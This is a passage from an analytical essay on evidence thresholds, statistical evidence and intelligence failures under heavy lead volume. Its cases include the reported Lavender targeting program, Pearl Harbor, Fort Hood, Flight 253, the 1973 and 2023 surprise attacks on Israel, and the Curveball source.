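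Kaplow's equivalent rule is to act when the odds that acting is right exceed the loss from acting wrongly divided by the gain from acting rightly. In one of his examples, a patient still has a 20% chance of being ill after an uninformative test. Treatment would save the patient's life if they are sick and do only a hundredth as much harm if they are healthy, so the doctor should treat. In another, an activity is 80% likely to be harmful, and further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability to about 98%. If wrongly banning the activity would do 100 times as much harm as rightly banning it would do good, that is still too low, because the threshold is just over 99%.

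Civil courts in the United States generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. This threshold is correct only if wrongly accepting a claim does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one.

The formula is simple because it makes several assumptions. It assumes that the probability is accurate, so a program's score is usable only if someone has tested how often such scores are right. It also assumes that both costs are in the same units and that acting correctly has no cost. Finally, it assumes that the only options are acting and doing nothing, though a third option, such as waiting for another satellite pass, will often be better than either.

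The threshold also assumes that the consequences of each decision don't depend on the others. An agency that acts on 10 cases, each with a 90% probability of being right, should expect one mistake, and an agency that acts on 10,000 such cases should expect 1,000. The threshold is the same for both because the benefits grow in proportion to the mistakes. But if the thousandth mistake does more harm than the first, for example because a population has turned against the force responsible, high volume increases the harm of a false positive and so raises the action threshold.

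### Whether accepting a claim involves a value judgement

So far we have treated a belief as a probability and considered the consequences of error only when somebody acts. Much reporting falls between holding a probability and acting on it. An analyst who writes "the vehicle is a launcher" in an imagery report accepts a hypothesis without giving its probability, and readers may treat the hypothesis as settled.

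Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must make value judgements because their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they set off the first atomic explosion.

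If he is right, volume may affect belief after all. When the queue is long, leaving a question open delays more work, so an agency might reasonably accept some claims sooner to move on.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Because one finding may inform many decisions, he argued, each user should weigh the consequences of error for their own decision. The same assessment of the depot, for example, might justify moving ships but not a bombing, and American intelligence agencies already leave that choice to decision-makers.

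Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting this hypothesis, like accepting any other, requires a value judgement. This does not seem to follow, because someone can be 80% confident that it will rain without first accepting the further hypothesis that the probability of rain is 80%.

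Jeffrey's position is harder to maintain for people who have to write reports. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for advisers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives analysts seven bands of likelihood. An analyst whose estimate wavers between 40% and 50% must choose "unlikely" or "roughly even chance", and can reasonably consider which error would do more harm.

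Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values cannot be kept entirely out of weighing evidence. Her best-known example, from other work, is a set of studies of the chemical dioxin in which pathologists disagreed about whether borderline slides of rat liver showed cancer. Someone had to classify each slide before anyone could calculate a probability. An engineer makes a similar choice between misses and false alarms when setting the score at which a program draws a box around a vehicle, and the analyst who receives the image may never learn what that score was.

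Douglas also argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but cannot replace evidence. The danger posed by a launcher can justify a low cut-off for flagging vehicles, but it does not make any particular vehicle more likely to be a launcher.

Her account fits machine-assisted work better than Jeffrey's does, because so many of the choices come before anyone states a probability. The argument about volume still holds for the probabilities themselves, but not for cut-offs, which an agency can move in response to a backlog or a shortage of leads. Moving a cut-off changes what a flag means.

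### The burden of proof and the flow of cases

The action threshold also takes people's conduct as given. This is reasonable for a doctor choosing a treatment, but a court's standard of proof affects how people behave. According to Kaplow, a lower standard deters more harmful acts, because offenders expect punishment more often. It also discourages harmless ones, because innocent people have more reason to fear a mistaken penalty. His rule for this setting is to impose a penalty when

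likelihood ratio > (chilled × loss) ÷ (deterred × gain)

"Chilled" is the number of harmless acts people would give up if the standard were slightly lower, and "deterred" is the number of harmful acts they would give up. The loss is the loss to society from each harmless act given up, and the gain is the benefit to society from each harmful act prevented. The rule leaves out the prior because its purpose is to influence future behaviour rather than to be right about the person in court.

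Authorities can achieve the same deterrence by looking harder, for example with machine search, or by punishing on weaker evidence. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, imagines monitors who detect 40% of harmful acts and wrongly pick up 10% of harmless ones. With 10% more monitors, the figures become 44% and 11%, so the ratio of harmful to harmless acts among the cases stays the same. Lowering the standard of proof instead adds only the cases that were too weak before, and these have the highest share of mistakes. He concludes that where extra enforcement is cheap, it is better to enforce heavily and demand strong evidence.

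AI makes searching much cheaper, so this reasoning supports a stricter standard for acting against people, even though a backlog encourages a looser one. That support is qualified because Kaplow's comparison leaves out the cost of handling cases once monitors have found them, and cheap searches can produce more cases than an agency can handle.

A strict standard can also backfire. If penalties become rare, people may commit more offences, which leads to more investigations and brings more innocent people under suspicion, even though each of them is less likely to be punished. Kaplow considers this plausible but not certain. His model assumes that people can tell what will get them punished. If a targeting program's criteria are secret, people cannot easily avoid the conduct that raises their scores, and they may give up much harmless conduct to be safe.

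### The gatecrasher puzzle

Even a very high probability sometimes seems too little to justify punishing someone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated this in 1977 with spectators at a rodeo, most of whom had not paid. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium and only ten of them bought tickets. John attended, so the probability that he is a gatecrasher is 99%, yet almost nobody thinks a court should convict him on that figure. Most people would accept a video of him climbing the fence as sufficient evidence, even if it were no more reliable than the statistic.

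*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) suggests that people find the evidence in such cases lacking because it has no causal connection to what happened. In Thomson's example, a taxi causes an accident at night, and six of the town's ten taxis belong to the Red Cab company. A witness's report that the taxi looked red has a causal connection, because the taxi's being red would explain what the witness saw, but the company's share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident. A jury that relied on that share would be right only by luck, and Thomson thinks it unjust to impose liability on that basis.

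She accepts some statistical evidence. For example, if the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

Enoch and colleagues focus on whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the believer would probably not have held it if it were false. The court's belief that John gatecrashed is not sensitive, because if he had bought a ticket, the crowd would still have been 99% gatecrashers and the court would still have convicted him. But Enoch and colleagues doubt that sensitivity should matter to the law for its own sake. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a legal system that bases verdicts on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

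Their own reason for distrusting bare statistics is practical. If courts convict on statistics about the crowd, John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* offers counterexamples to both the causal and sensitivity accounts, so philosophers have not settled what exactly is wrong with convicting John.

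A machine's score can resemble the video or the crowd, depending on its inputs. If a man's score is high because his phone was at a launch site during three launches, his taking part in them would explain the data. A score that is high because he is 25 and lives in a district where the group recruits would be just as high if he had nothing to do with the group.

But a causal connection is not enough. The flag in the city search is arguably sensitive, since a harmless person has only a 1% chance of being flagged, yet more than 99% of the people flagged are harmless. Thomson discusses a similar case, in which a witness sees that a killer has four unusual features. Only one man in ten million has all four, and the defendant, Mullins, does. If there are a billion men in the world, about 100 of them have all four features, so the probability that Mullins is the killer is 1%.

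The opposite problem arises where the base rate is high. Suppose 89% of the men in a district belong to an armed group and a program's flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A flagged man then has a probability of membership of just under 91%, which passes a 90% action threshold. Nearly all of that probability comes from the base rate among his neighbours. As with John, he would face almost the same probability whatever he did, so he has little reason to stay out of the group.

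A score alone could therefore justify serious action against a person only if the resulting probability is high enough and most of it comes from that person's own conduct. Few scores are likely to meet both conditions. An agency can test the second condition by estimating the probability without the person's age, district and relatives.

### Lavender

The Israeli army's reported use of a program called Lavender in Gaza is the best-known case of these questions arising in practice. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published with its sister outlet Local Call in April 2024, reported that in the first weeks of the war the program identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, making them and their homes potential targets for bombing. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. The magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian,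 according to Fortune (2024).

According to passages quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

Such a check adds almost no evidence. The officers said that an early review of several hundred people had found the program right about 90% of the time. If men made up 99% of the people it marked correctly and 95% of those it marked wrongly, confirming that a target is male would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. That would raise the probability that the program was right about the target from 90% to 90.4%. Spending 20 seconds on each name, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

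According to the investigation's text in Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, a writer using the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Under the follow-up rule, a 20-second check makes review slots plentiful and brings λ close to zero, but it does so by removing most of the value of each review.

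The officers also described constant pressure for more targets, and one said that the number of people marked kept changing with the threshold the army set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Changing the threshold would undermine the 90% figure. Suppose a program marks 10,000 people, 90% of them correctly, and a lower threshold then adds another 10,000, of whom half are militants. The whole list is now 70% correct, but someone added by the change has a 50% chance of being a militant. An officer who still relied on the earlier review would put that chance at 90%.

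A commander can have a sound reason to lower an action threshold, such as new evidence that the people being missed are more dangerous than previously thought. Running short of targets is not a sound reason, because it doesn't make anyone more likely to be a militant or reduce the harm of a mistaken strike. The formula is also too lenient here, since it assumes that acting on a correct judgement harms nobody else, but a strike on a correctly identified militant at home may kill his family.

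The army rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, saying that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. A database can still rank people, so the more important disagreement is over whether analysts carried out these examinations. Records of what they opened before each approval, and of the cut-off on each date, would do much to settle it.

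In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. By May, Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army said the report's figures were incorrect. Even if they are correct, they cannot be used to calculate Lavender's precision, because the dead include bystanders as well as people the army misidentified, and many strikes may not have involved the program.

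## When leads outnumber the people who check them

After a surprise attack, investigators usually find that the government already had warnings. One explanation for its failure to act is overload, in which analysts have so many reports that they miss the warnings or reach them too late. Another is mistaken belief, in which analysts read the warnings in time but explain them away because they are sure no attack is coming. Raising throughput without adding review capacity makes failure from overload more likely, but an agency could double its reviewers and still be surprised because of mistaken belief.

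Investigators can often tell overload from mistaken belief by tracing what happened to the warning. If the cause was overload, they should find that nobody read it, or that somebody read it late or in a hurry, whereas if it was mistaken belief, they should find that a competent person read it, understood it and dismissed it.

### Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, US intelligence could read some of Japan's most secret codes. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared. She used "signal" for a clue to a particular danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around it. She wrote that there was "as much noise as there were significant sounds" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*).

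In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. With hindsight, the request looks like preparation for bombing. But Tokyo was asking about ships in many other ports too, and some of the officers who read the message thought it just showed Japanese thoroughness.

Noise only partly explains why the attack on Pearl Harbor came as a surprise. According to *Critical Period*, a chapter of the army board of inquiry's findings, an official ranking of the dangers to Pearl Harbor had put air bombing first, air torpedo attack second and sabotage third. Yet when the navy secretary reached Hawaii after the attack, his first remark was that no one in Washington had expected it. Officials had thought of the right danger and then stopped expecting it. Wohlstetter recognised this and blamed people's attachment to their existing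 beliefs as well as noise, although readers of her book mostly remember the noise.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), added some more mundane causes, including dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" and people's inability to act until they are sure, by which time it is usually too late. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models that last problem as an analyst's choice between raising the alarm and waiting for more signals while the crisis develops.

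### Fort Hood

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. In the months before, the FBI had read 16 messages from him to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric in Yemen. The FBI's director asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to investigate. The Webster Commission produced one of the most detailed public accounts of how people review leads.

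Two people in the FBI's San Diego office, an agent and an analyst, reviewed everything the bureau acquired in its investigation of Aulaqi. By the day of the shooting they had reviewed 29,041 documents, about 1,525 a month or 70 to 75 each working day. In the busiest periods the average reached 132 a day. The analyst, who called it a "crushing volume", spent about 40% of his time on this work, and the agent spent about three hours a day.

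If the agent read every document, he had about two and a half minutes for each. Reviewers in a study that the Commission cites worked at a similar pace, judging the relevance of 21.5 documents an hour. They agreed with earlier reviewers of the same documents only 71% of the time. San Diego's average pace was therefore not unusual, but document review is unreliable even at that pace.

The software made the job harder. Until February 2009 it had no tool for linking a new message to earlier ones from the same person, so the agent relied on memory and notes. The analyst kept a spreadsheet, but he did not add Hasan to it. When the Commission ran a full-text search for Hasan's e-mail address, it found only nine of the 18 messages between the two men, though another type of search found all 18.

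Even so, the reviewers caught the first message. In December 2008 Hasan asked Aulaqi about Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow soldiers, and whether they would count as martyrs if they died. The analyst showed the message to the agent, who traced the sender to the Washington area. On 7 January 2009 the agent sent the FBI's Washington office a lead containing this message and a second one. He marked the lead routine and let that office decide what to do.

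A supervisor there took seven weeks to assign the lead, perhaps partly because his office was busy with threats to President Obama's inauguration. The investigator who received it, on loan from the Defense Department, first read it 90 days later, on the day an informal rule required him to finish it. He closed it within four hours.

The investigator did not know that the database of intercepted messages existed, so he did not search it. Hasan's electronic personnel file contained praise for his research on Islam and military service and recorded a recent promotion, but it omitted that his supervisors at the hospital had ranked him in the bottom quarter. The investigator concluded that the messages were research, and he and his supervisor decided against an interview. In their reply to San Diego, they said the messages had gone unanswered, but Aulaqi had replied twice, and San Diego had by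 then read another 12 messages from Hasan.

San Diego thought the assessment was "slim", but neither office pursued the matter. Each believed the other was responsible for Hasan, much as Schelling had described.

The long delays fit the overload explanation. In the testimony *Lessons from Fort Hood*, Winter (2012), the Commission's deputy chair, puts workload first among the reasons the assessment was "belated, incomplete, and rushed". The Commission is more cautious in its report. It says the delays suggest an overburdened squad, but that it could not judge what role workload played in the assessment.

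The investigator had four hours to spend, so overload does not explain why he never looked in the right database. He lacked training, and he was satisfied with the innocent explanation. The supervisor later said that his office would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages. It is unknown whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting. None of the messages threatened violence, and the Commission found that even reading Hasan's e-mail in the weeks before the shooting would not have revealed an imminent attack.

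*It's Not Just Whether Nidal Hasan's Emails Stuck Out* (emptywheel, 2012) calculates that Hasan's messages made up about a quarter of one percent of what the reviewers read in those months, and argues that they probably did not stand out. That is fair for the later messages, but the first one did stand out. The larger problem was that the reviewers judged the messages one at a time.

Suppose one in 1,000 of Aulaqi's correspondents is dangerous, and each of Hasan's 16 messages is 1.5 times as likely to come from a dangerous person as from a harmless one. One message raises the probability that he is dangerous from 0.1% to about 0.15%, and a reviewer would reasonably move on. If the messages were independent, all 16 together would have a likelihood ratio of about 657 and raise the probability to about 40%. They were not independent, because a genuine researcher might also have written many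 like them, so the real figure would be much lower. But if reviewers apply a follow-up threshold to each message separately, they can reject all 16 even when the sender, judged on all of them together, would easily meet it.

### Flight 253

Seven weeks after the Fort Hood shooting, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it descended towards Detroit. A White House review (2010) blamed human errors and "systematic breakdowns". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure, including overload and mistaken belief.

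Officials told the committee that the relevant reports were among thousands of others and that other threats had seemed more pressing. The National Counterterrorism Center was responsible for combining these reports but had too few analysts. Those analysts also had to search more than 28 databases and systems, most with a separate log-on, according to a review panel quoted in FAS's *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*. One FBI analyst could not open important reports because her computer profile was set up incorrectly.

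But analysts were also looking mainly for attacks by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch in Yemen, not in the United States. The two former chairs of the 9/11 Commission likewise called the case a failure of analysis rather than information sharing, according to ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010).

One of the most important failures had little to do with either explanation. After Abdulmutallab's father came forward, US embassy officials in Nigeria recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. Officials at the CIA and the counterterrorism centre reviewed the evidence and decided it didn't meet the standard for any watchlist. The Senate committee thought they had interpreted the standard too rigidly. Extra reviewers applying the same standard would probably have made the same decision.

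### Warnings that a belief explains away

The best evidence that mistaken beliefs can cause intelligence failures comes from Israel. After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on 6 October 1973, a commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, found that military intelligence had plenty of warning signs but trusted what Israelis came to call "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

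In the week before the October 1973 war, Egyptian and Syrian armies were massing against Israel, and the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families home. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior Israeli intelligence officer, wrote twice that Egypt's large military exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the reports on. The day before the attack, Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low.

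The exercise made most of the warnings nearly worthless as evidence of war. Troops move before a war, but they also move during an exercise, so a report of troop movements has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A hundred such reports would hardly have shifted an analyst who believed the troops were on an exercise. The evacuation of families was stronger evidence, because an exercise gave Moscow no obvious reason to order it.

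The inquiries into Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 describe something similar. The Israeli army's investigation, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. The army had prepared for ground raids at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas crossed at about 60. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault, which it code-named "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, acknowledged in March 2025 that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated either as a threat to prepare for.

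The New York Times reported in 2023 that an Israeli signals analyst had warned in July, three months before the attack, that a Hamas exercise closely matched the group's attack plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. This is a clear case of a signal that was found, explained and sent to the right people, then dismissed.

A mistaken belief can mislead analysts even without a flood of reports. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined why the CIA did not foresee the fall of the shah of Iran in 1979. Only a few analysts followed the country, and they knew little about the religious opposition. They assumed that the shah would use overwhelming force if the unrest seriously threatened him, so they took his restraint as a sign that it did not. No evidence could have disproved that assumption until it was too late.

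Still, cases like these can make a belief look more foolish than it was. Inquiries start from disasters, so they rarely count the times the same belief led analysts to dismiss a false alarm correctly. In May 1973 Israel went on alert for an Egyptian attack that did not come. The head of military intelligence had doubted that it would, and his judgement in October was more persuasive because he had been right in May.

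The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because an agency that takes every warning seriously will raise so many false alarms that its customers stop listening. He also argued that the more ambiguous the evidence, the more analysts rely on their preconceptions.

Overload and mistaken belief may reinforce each other. A reviewer with 70 documents to read by the end of the day needs to dismiss most of them quickly, and can do so by relying on a belief about what matters. The San Diego agent was watching for signs of what Aulaqi intended. In May 2009 Hasan sent a message that described another person's defence of suicide bombing and added that the logic "seems to make sense to me". The agent marked it as not pertinent because he thought it was about somebody else's opinion.

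### What a full queue does to reviewers

The post-mortems cannot isolate the effect of volume, because none compares the failure with similar weeks when reviewers had less to read. Queueing theory and laboratory experiments help somewhat.

Suppose an office can check ten leads a day on average, and leads arrive at random and vary in how long they take. In the standard model of such a queue, a lead spends on average this long between arriving and leaving:

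days in the system = 1 ÷ (leads the office can check per day − leads arriving per day)

With eight arrivals a day, the delay is half a day. With 9.5 it is two days, and with 9.9 it is ten, so a 4% increase in arrivals, from 9.5 to 9.9, makes the delay five times as long. At ten or more, the backlog keeps growing until somebody discards leads. An office that coped easily last month may fall far behind after a small increase, even though everyone is working as well as before. The delay can also weaken the check. Winter thinks the San Diego reviewers were thinking less about Hasan after the five-month wait, and that the wait may have kept them from connecting his later messages with the lead.

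Reviewers also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who seldom found anything gave up on each picture sooner.

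Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that some of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to answering "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that the effect often remained even when people could make corrections, and that newly trained airport screeners showed it too.

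Nobody has shown that the effect applies to intelligence files, but if it does, it would make the base-rate problem worse. In the search of a million city records, reviewers who missed 7% of the 90 correct flags would find about 84, while reviewers who missed 30% would find 63. Widening a search would then both add false flags and make reviewers worse at recognising the true ones.

Automated aids introduce an opposite danger, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust the aid over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, about 65% followed it.

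In a study reported in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice, those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make reviewers more likely to trust AI too much.

A reviewer may dismiss flags too quickly when most are wrong and accept them too quickly when most are right. In either case, the decision is weaker evidence about the particular lead than the agency assumes.

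### Why more reports can mean less information

The people and companies that send in leads also respond to incentives. Banks must report transactions that they suspect of being money laundering, and US institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2007 paper for the International Monetary Fund, the economist Előd Takáts modelled how fines can lead banks to report too much, which he called "crying wolf". In his model, a bank knows more than the government about which transactions are suspicious, and is fined if it fails to report one that proves criminal. If the fine is small, the bank reports only its strongest suspicions. As the fine rises, it protects itself by reporting weaker ones, until it reports everything and the government can no longer learn anything from a report.

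Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which ten are criminal, and the 100 it ranks as most suspicious include eight of those ten. Investigators have time to check 100. If the bank reports only its top 100, investigators will find eight crimes. If it reports all 10,000 without its ranking, the reports will include all ten crimes, but investigators who check 100 at random will find one only about one time in ten.

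Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would make the bank pay part of the cost of the review time its report takes.

Child-protection hotlines now face the same problem on a large scale. When technology companies in the United States find child sexual abuse material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The centre received about 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and about 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Both figures cover reports about AI-related material, whether a person or a machine filed the report.

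Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the total for 2025 exceeded one million, and that most came from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected to train AI. The centre said it could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not include the material's source. Amazon said it had set its scanning threshold low to avoid missing anything, and that this produced many false positives. This resembles the behaviour in Takáts's model. A 2024 law also raised the fine for a large platform's first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000, although nobody has shown that the higher fine caused the increase.

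Police have complained about machine-made tips too. In early 2026, the Guardian reported that an investigator testifying in New Mexico's case against Meta had called many of the company's tips "junk". The testimony came from one side of a lawsuit and doesn't measure the tips' precision. Meta defended its reporting.

American law can also make such tips slower to check. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. If a company skips a human review that would take a few seconds, an investigator may have to apply for a warrant before opening the file.

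### Matching the remedy to the cause

Hiring more reviewers to handle overload reduces delay more than it improves accuracy. If one reviewer finds 75% of relevant documents, two who each find that share and err independently will together find about 94%. San Diego already had two reviewers, who ideally both read everything, but they shared an office, a target and an idea of what mattered, so their errors were probably not independent.

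Triage, which means sorting leads so that the most promising come first, makes better use of an agency's reviewers. The Webster Commission recommended software that groups documents by meaning instead of by keyword. It cited a test in which six professional reviewers found 51% of the relevant documents, while such software found more than 95%. That test used legal documents, whose authors were not trying to hide from the software. Sorting by person is probably more important for a case like Hasan's. The FBI later added automatic linking of e-mails, but emptywheel points out that the tool would not have linked the messages Hasan sent through a form on Aulaqi's website.

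Triage also leaves some documents unread, so an agency needs to sample them. The Commission recommended checking samples of reviewers' decisions too. Such audits can measure common mistakes with little work but are poor at detecting rare ones. If an auditor examines 100 randomly chosen dismissals and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, which in a month of 1,500 documents would mean 45 mistakes. A random sample of 100 documents from the months when Hasan was writing would have had about a one-in-five chance of including any of his correspondence. Auditors would do better to sample more heavily where a mistake would matter most, such as later messages from anyone who is already the subject of a lead. They can also plant known cases in the queue to measure how many of them reviewers miss.

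Clearer rules alone would have fixed some of the failures at Fort Hood. After the shooting, the FBI abolished leads that the receiving office could choose to ignore, but the Commission concluded that this would not have changed the outcome. It saw more value in a rule, already written but not yet in force, that set out the minimum searches for every assessment. Under that rule, the Washington investigator would have had to search the database he had never heard of.

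None of these measures would have helped much in Israel in 1973 or 2023, because senior officers already knew about the warnings. When the problem is a mistaken belief, somebody has to look seriously for other explanations. After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assessments, and it still existed in October 2023. Betts had predicted that this kind of arrangement would disappoint because colleagues learn to discount a person whose job is to disagree.

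Before dismissing a type of warning, analysts could take the more practical step of writing down what they would expect to see if they were wrong. The list has to include signs that would appear early enough to act on, which the belief about the shah did not allow. Analysts who attributed Egypt's troop movements to an exercise could have listed departing families, unusual stocks of ammunition and cancelled leave. A machine that searches everything could help by looking for the few items on the list instead of adding to the reports that fit both an exercise and an attack.

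## When many reports share one source

An analyst who finds one of the signs on such a list will usually want a second report before relying on it. The second report corroborates the first to the extent that it adds support the first did not already supply. In terms of likelihood ratios (LR):

posterior odds = prior odds × LR of the first report × LR of the second report, given the first

The last term is the evidence the second report adds to the first. It equals the second report's own likelihood ratio if the two reports are independent, and 1 if the second copies the first.

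Independent reports can still agree. Two honest witnesses to the same event will usually tell similar stories because they both saw it.

Suppose a vehicle at the depot has a 10% chance of being a launcher before a guard at the gate calls it one. The guard correctly identifies 80% of launchers but mistakes 20% of trucks for launchers. Ten intelligence services each report what he told them, but each reverses his answer one time in ten.

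| Reports of a launcher | Probability if all come from one guard | Probability if each comes from a different, independent guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 30% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 99.97% |

One such report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Ten reports from the same guard make it almost certain that he said "launcher", but not that he was right. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as hearing him in person, and more retellings cannot raise it. An analyst who treated the ten as independent would get a ratio of about 35,000.

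That mistake is called circular reporting when one source's claim returns through several channels and analysts count it as several sources.

### Curveball

The best-documented example is the belief among American agencies, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, traces how they came to believe this. Nearly all the information came from an Iraqi chemical engineer with the codename Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not let the Americans do so themselves. It passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon that handles human sources, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

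In December 2000 American analysts wrote that their information came from "a single source" and that they could not confirm it. By September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile factories. A month later the agencies judged with "high confidence" in their joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, after saying in earlier estimates only that it could have them.

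The estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources, who were Curveball and three others with one report each. One was an asylum seeker who later took back his claim. Another had links to an Iraqi exile group, and Defense HUMINT had already declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But it had not recalled his report or attached a warning to it, and within two months analysts were using it again. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. A grader using the Admiralty Code might well have given Curveball's claim a 1, for "confirmed by other sources".

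The commission also criticised the short daily articles that intelligence agencies gave the president. It warned that a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic can look like confirmation even when the reports all come from the same source.

Analysts had other reasons to believe Curveball. Satellite images confirmed that some buildings he described existed, and American contractors found that his design for a mobile factory worked. One CIA manager rightly objected that the supporting information showed only that he had been to the places he described. A man who had worked at a site could describe its buildings whether or not he was lying about what went on inside, so the match had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for his account of the activity there. A trained engineer could also have invented a workable design.

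Satellite images did provide one check on his story, showing a wall across the trailers' route at the site where he said they operated. Analysts discounted this evidence, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the commission found that his influence extended beyond mobile factories to assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. Judgements on different subjects can therefore share a source, and a reader who sees several alarming judgements together may take each as support for the others.

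### How the doubts got lost

Several people had doubts about Curveball long before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him and noticed that Curveball was hung over and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. The officer mentioned this informally. CIA supervisors received his observations by e-mail on 4 February 2003, the day before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. Powell's claim about biological weapons relied mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

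In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported. That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up, and that the service would deny this publicly. The division chief passed on the warning but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources for the same judgement.

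The most harmful effect of false corroboration may be that it discourages people from checking weak evidence. People who think a claim has several supports have less reason to worry when one looks weak. If each doubter assumes the others' evidence is sound, nobody checks whether any of it is.

No one was clearly responsible for checking Curveball's credibility. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and left that judgment to analysts, who could assess whether his story was plausible but could not investigate him.

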